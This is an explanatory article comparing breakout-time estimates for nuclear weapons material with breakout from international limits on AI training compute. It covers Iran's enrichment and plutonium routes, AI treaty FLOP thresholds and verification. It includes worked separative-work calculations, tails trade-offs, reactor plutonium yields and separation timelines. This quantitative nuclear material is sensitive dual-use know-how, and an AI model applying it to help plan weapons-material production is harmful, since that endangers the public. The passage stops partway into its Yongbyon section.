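# Breakout time for repurposing AI training compute and for producing nuclear weapons material

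## What does breakout time measure?

Breakout time is how long an actor, starting with the capacity it already has, needs to reach a prohibited result after deciding to break a limit. Analysts developed the measure for states with civilian nuclear programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. More recently, researchers who study international limits on artificial intelligence have applied it to the chips that train AI models. A state could lawfully own many of these chips, run finished models on them for years, and then switch them to a training run that an agreement forbids. Breakout time measures how long this would take, and so how long others would have to stop it.

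### Nuclear and computing terms

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share, usually with centrifuges that spin uranium in gaseous form at high speed. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90%, according to the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched. Plutonium, the other bomb material, occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it by irradiating uranium fuel, and an operator then has to separate it from the spent fuel.

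Analysts convert nuclear material into a number of bombs using the significant quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines this in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Nearly 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment contains that much uranium-235, so some accounts give 28 kg instead. The significant quantity is a convention that allows for losses in processing, and a real weapon might need somewhat less. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that the agency's advisers offered their detection goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the agency accepted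 them on those terms. Nearly every published breakout figure for uranium still uses 25 kg.

On the computing side, an AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, and a data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands, with their power and cooling. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Training means making or improving a model, and inference means running a finished one, for instance to answer customers' questions. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

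The nuclear comparison applies because training and inference use the same chips. A data centre that serves customers can also be used for a forbidden training run, just as a centrifuge plant that supplies a power station can supply a weapons programme.

### What an estimate has to specify

A breakout figure means very little until its author has stated four things:

1. the stock and equipment the actor starts with;
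2. the result that counts as having broken out;
3. how hard, and how competently, the actor works towards it;
4. whether the clock starts at the decision or at the first visible violation.

Changing only the assumed starting position can halve a breakout estimate. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated Iran's breakout time in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, shortly before the 2015 agreement that restricted the country's programme. Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges running. He estimated that they would need six to seven months to make one weapon's worth of material from natural uranium, but three months from the 3.5% enriched uranium that Iran also held. Switching on the nearly 9,000 other centrifuges that were installed but idle would also bring the natural-uranium figure down to about three months, so an analyst has to decide whether to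 count idle machines.

Assumptions about effort are easier to miss. Simon Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute in 2021, used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin to calculate a breakout time of one month for a hypothetical Iranian plant, but he noted that the calculation assumes perfect performance, which he thought unlikely. Similarly, a US official told the Congressional Research Service in 2022 that the government's estimate for building the weapon itself reflected Iran's "fastest reasonable path". Estimates also depend on whether tasks overlap. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran would have needed at least a year to make the material, and US intelligence thought the remaining work on a weapon would also take a year. Officials assumed Iran could do both at once, so they estimated about one year in total, instead of the two years they would have estimated if Iran had to do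 one after the other.

Assuming that a state takes the fastest path suits a government that mainly fears reacting too late. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on how long breakout would take and a poor forecast of what a state would do.

Breakout time can be counted from the actor's decision to break out or from the first visible violation. Because an actor can do a good deal of preparation before anyone sees a violation, counting from the decision gives a longer figure for the same conduct. Outsiders usually learn the date of the decision only afterwards, if at all, so a warning system that depends on visible violations has less time to work with than the longer figure suggests.

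### One programme, several end points

Estimates for Iran show how much breakout time depends on the chosen end point. In March 2022, a US State Department official said Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon in as little as one week. The Congressional Research Service records another State Department estimate, from a month later, that the remaining steps towards a weapon would take about one year. These estimates are compatible because the first covers only producing the material, while the second covers turning it into a device fit for an explosive test. A warhead that a missile can carry is a later end point still.

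If the concern is an arsenal rather than a single weapon, the time needed to produce material for several weapons also matters. *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (The Algemeiner, 2023) reports a September 2023 estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, that Iran could make enough material for one weapon in 12 days and for six within a month. Producing uranium for the five additional weapons would take less than three weeks, far less time than turning uranium into one working device. The headline equates the material with a weapon, which is a common and large error.

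The IAEA's "conversion time" ends at yet another point, when nuclear material has become the finished metal parts of a device, before assembly. For pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, the agency estimates one to three weeks, assuming that all the necessary facilities exist and that the state has already tested its processes and built the non-nuclear components. The estimate is little help in predicting when a state that has done none of this would have a weapon.

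AI has no settled equivalent of the significant quantity, and proposals differ on what the forbidden result should be.

The simplest candidate is a training run above a FLOP limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four set strict limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and four leave the number open. At constant speed, raising the limit a thousandfold makes breakout time a thousand times longer. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 operations a second would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^27 in a little over three years.

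Inspectors can check a FLOP limit, but it is a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they set their threshold low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls limits on large training runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. Much of the danger may come from running existing models or developing them further, and better algorithms will let smaller runs produce dangerous models.

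An agreement could therefore define the forbidden result as a model with a particular capability, such as automating AI research. This would be closer to what people fear, but it would make breakout time much harder to calculate. Nobody can yet determine how much computation it would take to get from a permitted model to the forbidden one, and the amount falls as methods improve. The uranium estimates don't have this problem because the amount of material counted as one weapon's worth is fixed.

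The result might instead be relative, such as overtaking a rival that has kept to the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it catches the halted leader after 12 months. With the leader's computing capacity and the same six-month lag, it would need 4.4 months. Gan presents these figures as outputs of an illustrative scenario, not as measurements of real countries.

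The same model gives a very different breakout time if the end point changes. Suppose the leader notices nothing and completes a planned 36-month pause. By then the follower has been ahead of the leader's frozen position for some time, but the leader restarts and still reaches the model's final milestone first, in month 39.6. That milestone is an AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. So with the same chips and growth rates, the follower breaks out after a year if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it against the other, but never breaks out if all that matters is who reaches the final milestone first. I expect most negotiators to disagree about this end point before they disagree about any of the numbers.

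### Open and covert breakout

In an open breakout, the actor uses capacity that inspectors already know about and accepts that they will probably notice. In a covert breakout, or "sneak-out", it uses hidden capacity to reach the prohibited result. Bateman and Acton (2026) still use both terms in *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*, where they ask how fast Iran could "break out" or "sneak out".

Most published breakout figures describe only open breakout. The one-year figure attached to the 2015 agreement was based on Iran using its declared sites, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government long thought Iran more likely to use covert ones. A long breakout time at declared plants therefore offers little reassurance about a state that also has undeclared ones. A state could also combine the two routes, and Heinonen describes one that makes low-enriched uranium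 at a known plant and finishes enriching it at a small hidden one. The AI counterpart of a hidden plant would be a stock of chips outside the monitored data centres, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans any concentration above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

Heinonen adds a slower route, "creep-out", in which a state exceeds its limits a little at a time. An interim deal of November 2013 required Iran to keep its stock of 3.5% enriched uranium below 7.5 tons, but Heinonen found no later IAEA report that showed the stock below that limit. Breakout time is hard to apply to creep-out because creep-out has no single starting moment. Each small excess also puts the state in a better position to break out later.

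A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty under its exit clause has not broken any limit, but the other parties still need time to adjust. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, a period based on the fastest recorded construction of a frontier data centre.

### Time to notice and time to act

Breakout time matters because of what other parties can do with it. The basic condition is:

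detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time here is how long the other parties take to find the violation, and response time is how long their countermeasure takes to work. The response window, the period in which someone can still prevent the result, is breakout time minus detection time.

Heinonen gave rough estimates for Iran. If Iran did not hide its work, inspectors would notice within perhaps two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's governing board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did hide it, confirmation would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples, with Iran's explanations, would take at least another month. He estimated that the rest of the world would then have three or four months to act, which he called extremely short.

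The AI version has the same form. In Gan's model, the total time the leader takes to discover a secret advance and then restart its own programme must be less than the time the follower needs to catch up. But while the parties to the Iran agreement wanted to bring the violator back into compliance, Gan's leader responds by racing again, which may keep it ahead but does not restore the pause.

Finding a violation and agreeing that it is one are separate tasks. Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic weapons. The assessment listed three tasks, which were collecting information, judging whether any cheating was strategically significant, and taking countermeasures in time. Simple versions of the inequality tend to omit the second. Heinonen expected that a dispute over what counted as a breach could last many months, all of which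 would be lost from the time available to respond.

The IAEA's glossary uses "detection time" differently from the inequality above. In the glossary, it means the time *available* for detecting a step towards a weapon, so a longer detection time is better, whereas in the inequality it is worse.

### From arms control to AI

Arms controllers were working on the problem of breakout well before Iran's programme made the phrase "breakout time" familiar. American and Soviet negotiators had to ask how far a cheating side could get before the other could respond. Writers on nuclear disarmament used "breakout" for a state that renounced nuclear weapons and then built them, openly or in secret. Henderson distinguishes two senses of the word. In the legal sense, a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the technical sense, which is the one that came to be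 quantified, it acquires a weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it.

For Iran, the phrase was in public use by February 2009, when the Institute for Science and International Security reported that the country had reached "nuclear weapons breakout capability". According to a timeline carried by KTVZ, an American broadcaster, this meant that Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for one weapon if it enriched the material further. An IAEA official cautioned against drawing such conclusions. During the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement, breakout time became a way to set targets for the limits on enrichment and to argue for the result. A State Department official later described it to the Congressional Research Service as "an important political yardstick". The Service's briefing that quotes the official also says that the concept does not accurately measure Iran's nuclear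 weapons capability.

The AI proposals adopted the problem first and the vocabulary more gradually. In 2025, researchers working on verification studied how inspectors could confirm that known chips were not being used for a large training run, and Scher and colleagues published a full treaty text that November. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, which recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under the plan, each country would declare its computing capacity and admit inspectors to count chips and audit data centres. Gan then asked whether a country that complied with Plan A would have time to respond to one that did not, as negotiators had asked about the Iran agreement.

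## How long does it take to enrich uranium to weapons grade?

Analysts estimate the time by dividing the amount of enrichment required by what the plant can do in a year, then adding the time needed to get the plant ready. A standard formula gives the amount of enrichment, and the result is easy to check. The plant's output and the preparation time depend on judgements about the particular programme. Published estimates differ mainly because analysts make different judgements about these or assume different amounts of uranium per weapon.

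### Separative work

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and divides it into two streams. The product has a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste stream, called the tails, has a lower share. Let F, P and W stand for the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and xF, xP and xW for the share of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so two balances hold:

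F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

Together they give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium from 0.711% to 90% uranium-235 and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Each kilogram of product requires (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of natural uranium. The other 217 kg become tails.

The balances give the quantity of material but not the effort of separating it. For that, analysts use a "value function", which measures how far a mixture is from an even split between the two isotopes:

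V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. It is 5.771 for 0.3% tails, 4.869 for natural uranium, 2.650 at 5%, 0.832 at 20%, 0.081 at 60% and 1.758 at 90%. The separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of everything that enters it:

S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

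V is a pure number, so S comes out in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. A course note, MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), explains why this odd-looking quantity is useful. S is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal cascade, and so to the equipment and energy the job requires. A cascade is a set of linked centrifuges that pass uranium from one to the next, and an ideal one loses no work by mixing streams of different enrichment. Analysts can therefore rate each centrifuge in SWU per year and divide:

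breakout time = S / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year) + set-up time

### A worked example

Take one significant quantity, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Starting from natural uranium with 0.3% tails, each kilogram of product takes

1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

so 27.8 kg takes about 5,400 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 13 months. The same calculation for uranium that the state has already partly enriched gives much shorter times, before any allowance for set-up:

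| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Separative work | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6,070 kg | 5,400 SWU | 13 months |
| 5% | 0.7% | 580 kg | 1,200 SWU | 3 months |
| 20% | 5% | 160 kg | 260 SWU | 19 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 60 SWU | 5 days |

The tails get richer down the table because a state with a stock of enriched uranium has no reason to extract all the uranium-235 from it. Tails of 0.7% are about as enriched as natural uranium. The operator can return tails of 5% or 20% to the stock and use them as feed for another round.

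In his fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Heinonen estimated that the same job takes about 5,000 SWU, assuming natural uranium as the feed and about 27 kg of product. The formula gives almost exactly 5,000 SWU for 27 kg of 90% uranium if the tails are 0.33%, so his figure and the 5,400 above come from the same calculation with slightly different inputs.

These amounts are small by the standards of civilian industry. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU of enrichment a year. A plant that could fuel one such reactor could instead make about 27 significant quantities a year from natural uranium, or one every two weeks.

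### Why most of the work comes first

Enrichment removes uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 19 at 5% enrichment and four at 20%, and at 90% there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. The plant has therefore removed about 120 of the original 140 by the time the uranium reaches 5%. It also has far less material left to handle, because each kilogram of the 90% product in the table requires 218 kg of natural uranium but only about 21 kg of uranium at 5%.

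By the table's figures, making the 580 kg of 5% uranium takes about 4,150 SWU and raising it to 90% takes another 1,200, roughly the same total as the 5,400 SWU needed to go straight from natural uranium. A state that holds enough 5% uranium has thus done about 78% of the work. At 20% it has done about 95%, and at 60% about 99%.

Holdren gets somewhat lower shares, with 71% of the work done when the uranium reaches 5% enrichment and 97% done at 60%. He assumes a final enrichment of 93% and keeps the tails at 0.3% throughout, which uses less feed but leaves more work for the final stage. By either estimate, a state can do most of the enrichment work for a bomb while making ordinary reactor fuel.

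A plant can produce much more weapons-grade uranium if it starts with uranium that is already partly enriched. *Uranium Enrichment*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of a plant with nearly 6,000 early-generation centrifuges. In a year, it could make about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, or about 180 kg from uranium already enriched to 3.5%.

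### From an ideal plant to a real one

The simple formula assumes that the plant never breaks down and its operators make no mistakes. *New Uranium Enrichment Calculator*, from the Federation of American Scientists, introduces a tool for predicting when Iran could first have enough material. It describes the result as a "not before" date because the calculation leaves out the management errors and supply problems that slow every real project.

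The Institute for Science and International Security, whose estimates for Iran news reports often quote, corrects the ideal-cascade formula to better reflect what a real plant could do. *New Estimates of Iran's Breakout Capabilities at Declared Sites* (Albright and Burkhard, 2019) introduced the Institute's calculator, which bases these corrections on data about how Iran's machines had performed and on several years of computer simulations that the Institute ran with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia.

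*Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) explains that the calculator allows for broken centrifuges and for cascades that are far from ideal. It also assumes that Iran would enrich in four steps, from natural uranium to 3.5%, then to 20%, 60% and finally weapons grade. A state with enough low-enriched uranium for a weapon can skip the first step. If it has only some of what it needs, it also has to take natural uranium through all four steps. Albright and Burkhard left uranium enriched to below 2%, about a quarter of Iran's enriched stock in early 2020, out of the calculation because Iran would have had to modify its cascades to use it and would have saved little or no time.

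The calculator also includes centrifuges that Iran had put into storage under the 2015 agreement and could reinstall during a breakout, at two cascades a month for the oldest type. Because the plant's capacity would grow during the breakout, dividing the enrichment work required by a single annual capacity no longer gives the right answer. Enriching enough weapons-grade uranium for a second weapon would also take less time than for the first, provided the low-enriched uranium did not run out.

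One of their hypothetical cases shows how much these corrections matter. A plant has 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a second-generation Iranian model, each doing 3.6 SWU a year. It must make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from an ample supply of 3.5% enriched uranium. With 0.7% tails, the simple formula gives about 1,360 SWU, which would take the plant a month and a half, or two months with a two-week allowance for set-up. The Institute's calculator, with the same two weeks included, gives 3.1 months.

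The corrected figure is probably more accurate, but it is not precise. When Albright and Burkhard adjusted the Institute's 2013 simulations to the same centrifuge output, they got 3.8 months for this plant, compared with 3.1 from the calculator. Past cases can't settle the difference because, as Lincy and Milhollin (2025) point out in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, published by the monitoring project Iran Watch, no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and rushed to build a weapon.

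The Institute calls its result a "realistic minimum", or a credible worst case. It includes the losses that any small centrifuge programme would suffer, but not every delay that Iran's programme has met in practice. Albright and Burkhard say they don't offer a most likely time because Iran's programme was changing fast and Iran was secretive about its breakout capabilities, which would have made an average estimate highly uncertain. They argue that an analyst could always lengthen the estimate by assuming more problems, but would have no good basis for deciding how many, and that Iran might do better than expected. They want the estimate to measure risk, so they look for the shortest time that fits what is known about the programme.

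FAS, the Institute, and Lincy and Milhollin all publish minimum times, but these are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions. FAS assumes no errors, Lincy and Milhollin assume that the centrifuges run continuously at their proven or estimated output, and the Institute allows for breakage and imperfect cascades. For the same programme, the Institute's estimate should therefore be the longest, even if everyone agrees about the facts.

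### Tails, machines and set-up time

The level of uranium-235 left in the tails is a choice. Commercial operators usually leave between 0.2% and 0.4%, and Holdren explains that they choose higher tails when uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive. A state in a hurry faces a similar trade-off between feed and time. If it has plenty of feed, it can leave more uranium-235 behind and finish sooner. For 27.8 kg of 90% uranium at a plant of 5,000 SWU a year, the formula gives:

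| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.2% | 4,890 kg | 6,300 SWU | 15 months |
| Natural | 0.4% | 8,010 kg | 4,700 SWU | 11 months |
| 5% | 0.3% | 530 kg | 1,500 SWU | 3.7 months |
| 5% | 2% | 820 kg | 830 SWU | 2 months |

With 5% feed, raising the tails from 0.3% to 2% nearly halves the time but requires about 50% more feed. Henderson's examples in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* keep the tails at 0.4%, even with 19.75% feed, although Henderson mentions that some breakout scenarios could involve 2% tails. At 0.4% tails, 19.75% feed requires 17.7 SWU per kilogram of 90% uranium, compared with only 9.4 SWU in the worked example, which uses 20% feed and 5% tails. An estimate that uses commercial tails can therefore overstate the minimum time for a state with a large stock of enriched uranium.

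The output of the centrifuges matters just as much, and outsiders have to infer it. It varies so much by type that a count of centrifuges is of little use without knowing which types they are. Holdren estimates that Iran's oldest machines each produce 0.8 to 1 SWU a year and its newest 6 to 10, while a typical modern commercial centrifuge in Europe or the United States produces about 50.

Estimates of a centrifuge's output vary even when its type is known. Iran has claimed about 10 SWU a year for its IR-6 model. Lincy and Milhollin use 6.6, which they calculated from how much low-enriched uranium the machines must have produced to keep other cascades supplied. On their figure, 3,000 IR-6 centrifuges would need about two and a half months to make enough material for one weapon from natural uranium, compared with a little over a month and a half on Iran's figure. The Institute's 2013 simulations,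 which included two weeks for set-up, gave an even wider range for 3,000 IR-2m machines, from 4.5 months if each did 3 SWU a year to 2.2 months if each did 5. Under the simple formula, that increase in output would have cut the time only to about 2.9 months.

The starting stock is uncertain too, because the IAEA reports some of Iran's uranium as enriched "up to" a given level. For the stock of February 2020, Albright and Burkhard calculated 3.1 months if the usable uranium was at 4.5% and 4.6 months if at 3.5%. The 1.5-month difference has several causes. The lower enrichment itself adds about 0.4 months, and a shortage of feed adds another 0.4. Iran had 1,113 kg of usable material, measured as the gas that centrifuges process, but at 3.5% it would have needed 1,250 kg, so it would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium.

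The remaining two-thirds of a month is set-up time, which Albright and Burkhard included in the longer estimate but not in the shorter one. They note that including it would raise the shorter estimate to about 3.5 months. Their published range of 3.1 to 4.6 months therefore makes the physical uncertainty look larger than it was.

Set-up time is the period when operators are preparing the plant for its new task and it is not yet enriching. Two weeks of set-up adds only about 4% to the 13 months in the worked example if a state starts from natural uranium, but it turns 5 days into 19 if the state starts from 60% enriched uranium. The other inputs matter less in the second case. To allow for the vagueness of "up to 60%", Lincy and Milhollin treat the uranium as 54% enriched and assume 1% tails, which gives 96 SWU for one weapon, against about 60 in the worked example. At the combined capacity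 they estimate for Iran's main plants in May 2025, about 130 SWU a day, the difference is roughly six hours. Once a state holds highly enriched uranium, an estimate of its breakout time therefore depends mostly on a guess about how quickly its operators can prepare the plant, which can't be calculated from the separative-work formula.

### How much uranium counts as one weapon

Apart from set-up time, breakout time is proportional to the amount of material required. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235, while the Institute uses 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which at 90% enrichment contains only 22.5 kg of uranium-235. Lincy and Milhollin assume 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, of which about a fifth would be lost in processing. A plant of 5,000 SWU a year starting from natural uranium would need 13 months to produce the IAEA's amount, between 11 and 12 months for the Institute's, and just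 over 9 months for Lincy and Milhollin's.

Confusing uranium with uranium-235 causes much bigger errors when the uranium is less enriched. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, give two examples. *The Economist* had paraphrased an Israeli official as saying that Iran's 100 kg of 20% uranium would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it to 90%. But 100 kg at 20% contains 20 kg of uranium-235, which is less than one significant quantity, and further enrichment cannot add any. The White House had described 400 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for 16 bombs, apparently by dividing by 25. Some of that material was far below weapons grade. If the average enrichment was 36%, the 400 kg contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six significant quantities.

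Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has long argued that the significant quantity itself is too high. In his paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, he called the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and recalled his group's proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight. This would lower the uranium value to roughly 3 kg of uranium-235 and shorten the 13 months in the worked example to seven weeks.

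The US Department of Energy also uses a lower figure than the IAEA for at least one material. It counts 4 kg of plutonium instead of 8 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary (Moore 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). Moore also explains that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though it is commonly misread that way.

The significant quantity has been hard to change partly because the IAEA plans its inspections around it, aiming to visit often enough that a state cannot divert that much material between visits. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is already short of money, so any proposal to change the figure becomes a political fight among the member states. The figure's persistence is therefore not evidence that it is right.

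Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues make a better case for keeping the significant quantity as a unit of measurement. They accept that capable states can build weapons with much less material, but the amount depends on the skill of the designers, which outsiders seldom know. The significant quantity at least gives everyone the same reference point. Lincy and Milhollin, who discuss estimates lower than their own, think Iran might still use more material if it wanted greater confidence that its weapons would work.

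The dispute over the amount matters little when comparing one year with another, because changing the amount shifts all the estimates in the same direction, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a particular breakout time is long enough. If Cochran's figure were right for a given state, limits designed to guarantee a year's warning would provide about six weeks. A government that relies on such limits therefore needs to judge how skilled that state's weapon designers are, even though the standard calculation covers only enrichment.

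## How long does it take to get plutonium from an existing reactor?

The answer ranges from a week or two to about a year and a half, depending on how much of the process the state has already completed. Enrichment is a single kind of work, but plutonium has to go through five stages, usually at several facilities:

1. Irradiation: uranium fuel sits in a running reactor, where some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium.
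2. Discharge: operators take the fuel out.
3. Cooling: the fuel waits in storage while its most intense radioactivity dies away.
4. Separation, also called reprocessing: a shielded chemical plant extracts the plutonium.
5. Conversion: a further facility turns the extracted compound into metal.

Each batch of fuel goes through these stages in order. But a state that lacks a separation plant can build one while its fuel is still in the reactor or cooling, so those two waits overlap:

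breakout time = max(irradiation + discharge + cooling, building a separation plant) + separation + conversion

Here "max" means the longer of the two. A stage the state has already completed counts as zero, so the slowest remaining stage largely determines the total time.

### A reactor's yearly output

Splitting one gram of uranium releases a little under one megawatt-day of heat, which is one megawatt sustained for a day. In a reactor built to make plutonium, roughly one atom of uranium-238 becomes plutonium for every atom that splits, so a rule of thumb is about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (US National Research Council, 2005) gives a net figure of 0.9 to 1.0 grams for graphite and heavy-water reactors, which can run on natural uranium. This figure applies only at low burn-up, when operators remove the fuel after drawing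 little heat from it. If the fuel stays in longer, the reactor also splits much of the plutonium it has made.

The yearly estimate is then a single multiplication:

plutonium per year = thermal power × 365 days × availability × grams per megawatt-day

Availability is the share of the year's maximum heat that the reactor really delivers. At 80% availability and 0.9 grams, the rule gives:

| Thermal power | Heat per year | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
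|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 7,300 megawatt-days | 6.6 kg | 15 months |
| 40 MW | 11,680 megawatt-days | 10.5 kg | 9 months |

The smaller reactor therefore produces less than one significant quantity in a year, and the larger one produces more. Using the full gram would shorten the times to about 13 and 8 months. Availability affects the times more. The National Research Council assumes that a 25 MW reactor runs for 250 full-power days a year, or 68% of the time, and calculates that it would produce 5.5 kg a year. At that rate, 8 kg would take nearly a year and a half. All these times would halve if the target were the 4 kg that the US Department of Energy counts instead of 8 kg.

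A reactor running at full power makes plutonium at a nearly fixed rate, so a state can't speed up this stage the way it can speed up enrichment.

### Cooling, separation and conversion

Fuel fresh from a reactor is dangerous to go near. According to the National Research Council, a power-reactor fuel assembly removed early, at a burn-up suited to weapons, would still deliver nearly 40,000 rem an hour at its surface after two years of cooling. At that rate, a person would receive 500 rem in about 45 seconds, a dose that kills about half the people who receive it.

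Operators can partly choose how long to let spent fuel cool before separating the plutonium. In his paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Cochran writes that fuel from power reactors normally cools for 180 days or more. Low burn-up fuel needs less time. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, operators waited only 32 to 50 days and had plutonium within a week of starting to process a batch.

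Estimates of the time needed to build a small, hasty separation plant are also short. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that allowed four to six months from the start of construction, with the first plutonium metal about a week later. A Sandia National Laboratories study put the preparation time at about eight months. These figures are better treated as minimums. According to the National Research Council, the technology is so demanding that major industrial countries have built plants that failed almost immediately, and abandoned them because repairs would have cost too much. One was General Electric's plant at Morris, Illinois. Those were commercial plants that had to run for years, so their failure doesn't prove that a cruder plant couldn't produce 8 kg, but it does make it look optimistic to expect a first attempt to work on schedule.

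Conversion is the shortest stage. The IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks applies to plutonium compounds as well as uranium, and Cochran thinks three weeks is generous.

With these durations, the formula gives very different times for different starting points:

| Starting point | Slowest missing stage | Time to 8 kg of metal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW reactor with fresh fuel, no separation plant | Irradiation | About 17 months |
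| The same reactor with 8 kg already in its fuel, no separation plant | Building the plant | 5 to 9 months |
| Cooled spent fuel and a working separation plant | Separation | A few weeks to several months |
| Separated plutonium | Conversion | 1 to 3 weeks |

The first two rows describe the same equipment, but in the second row the reactor has already run for 15 months, perhaps lawfully, before the state decides to break out. An estimate that starts with fresh fuel would overstate the time for any reactor that has been operating for a while.

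### Arak: a reactor without a separation plant

Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, now called Khondab, has never run. Iran designed it to produce 40 MW of heat, which would have yielded about 10.5 kg of plutonium a year. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* lists its intended purpose as making medical isotopes. Iran has no known plant for separating plutonium, so it would still have needed one even if it had finished the reactor.

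The 2015 agreement lengthened several stages. It required Iran to remove the original core vessel and rebuild the reactor to run on low-enriched fuel at no more than 20 MW. Halving the power alone would cut the estimate to about 5.3 kg a year. Low-enriched fuel would reduce it further, because uranium-238 would absorb a smaller share of the neutrons. Iran also agreed to send its spent fuel abroad and not to separate plutonium for 15 years. A government that later wanted to break out would therefore have lacked a productive reactor, a stock of spent fuel and a plant to process it.

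Iran never completed the redesign, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arak Nuclear Complex* still lists as ongoing. Israel struck the site in June 2025 and, as Dawn reported, said it had aimed at the reactor's core seal, which it called key to producing plutonium. The IAEA said at the time that the reactor was unfinished and held no nuclear material, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A second attack, on 27 March 2026, hit the neighbouring heavy water plant. Al Arabiya's *Iran's heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the plant suffered severe damage, while Nuclear Engineering International said it was unclear whether the reactor had been hit again.

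The nine months in the table are therefore a poor guide to Iran today. Iran would first have to finish a damaged reactor and secure heavy water for it, and then build a separation plant. In the U.S. government's view, Iran would also be defying UN resolutions that are back in force and require it to suspend heavy-water work and reprocessing.

### Yongbyon: a reactor with a separation plant

North Korea's Yongbyon complex has a reactor and a separation plant side by side, and outsiders have dated most of the stages of plutonium production there. It is not a current breakout case, because North Korea has had nuclear weapons for two decades. The main reactor is usually called the 5 MW reactor after its electrical output, but plutonium production depends on its heat output, which is 25 MW.

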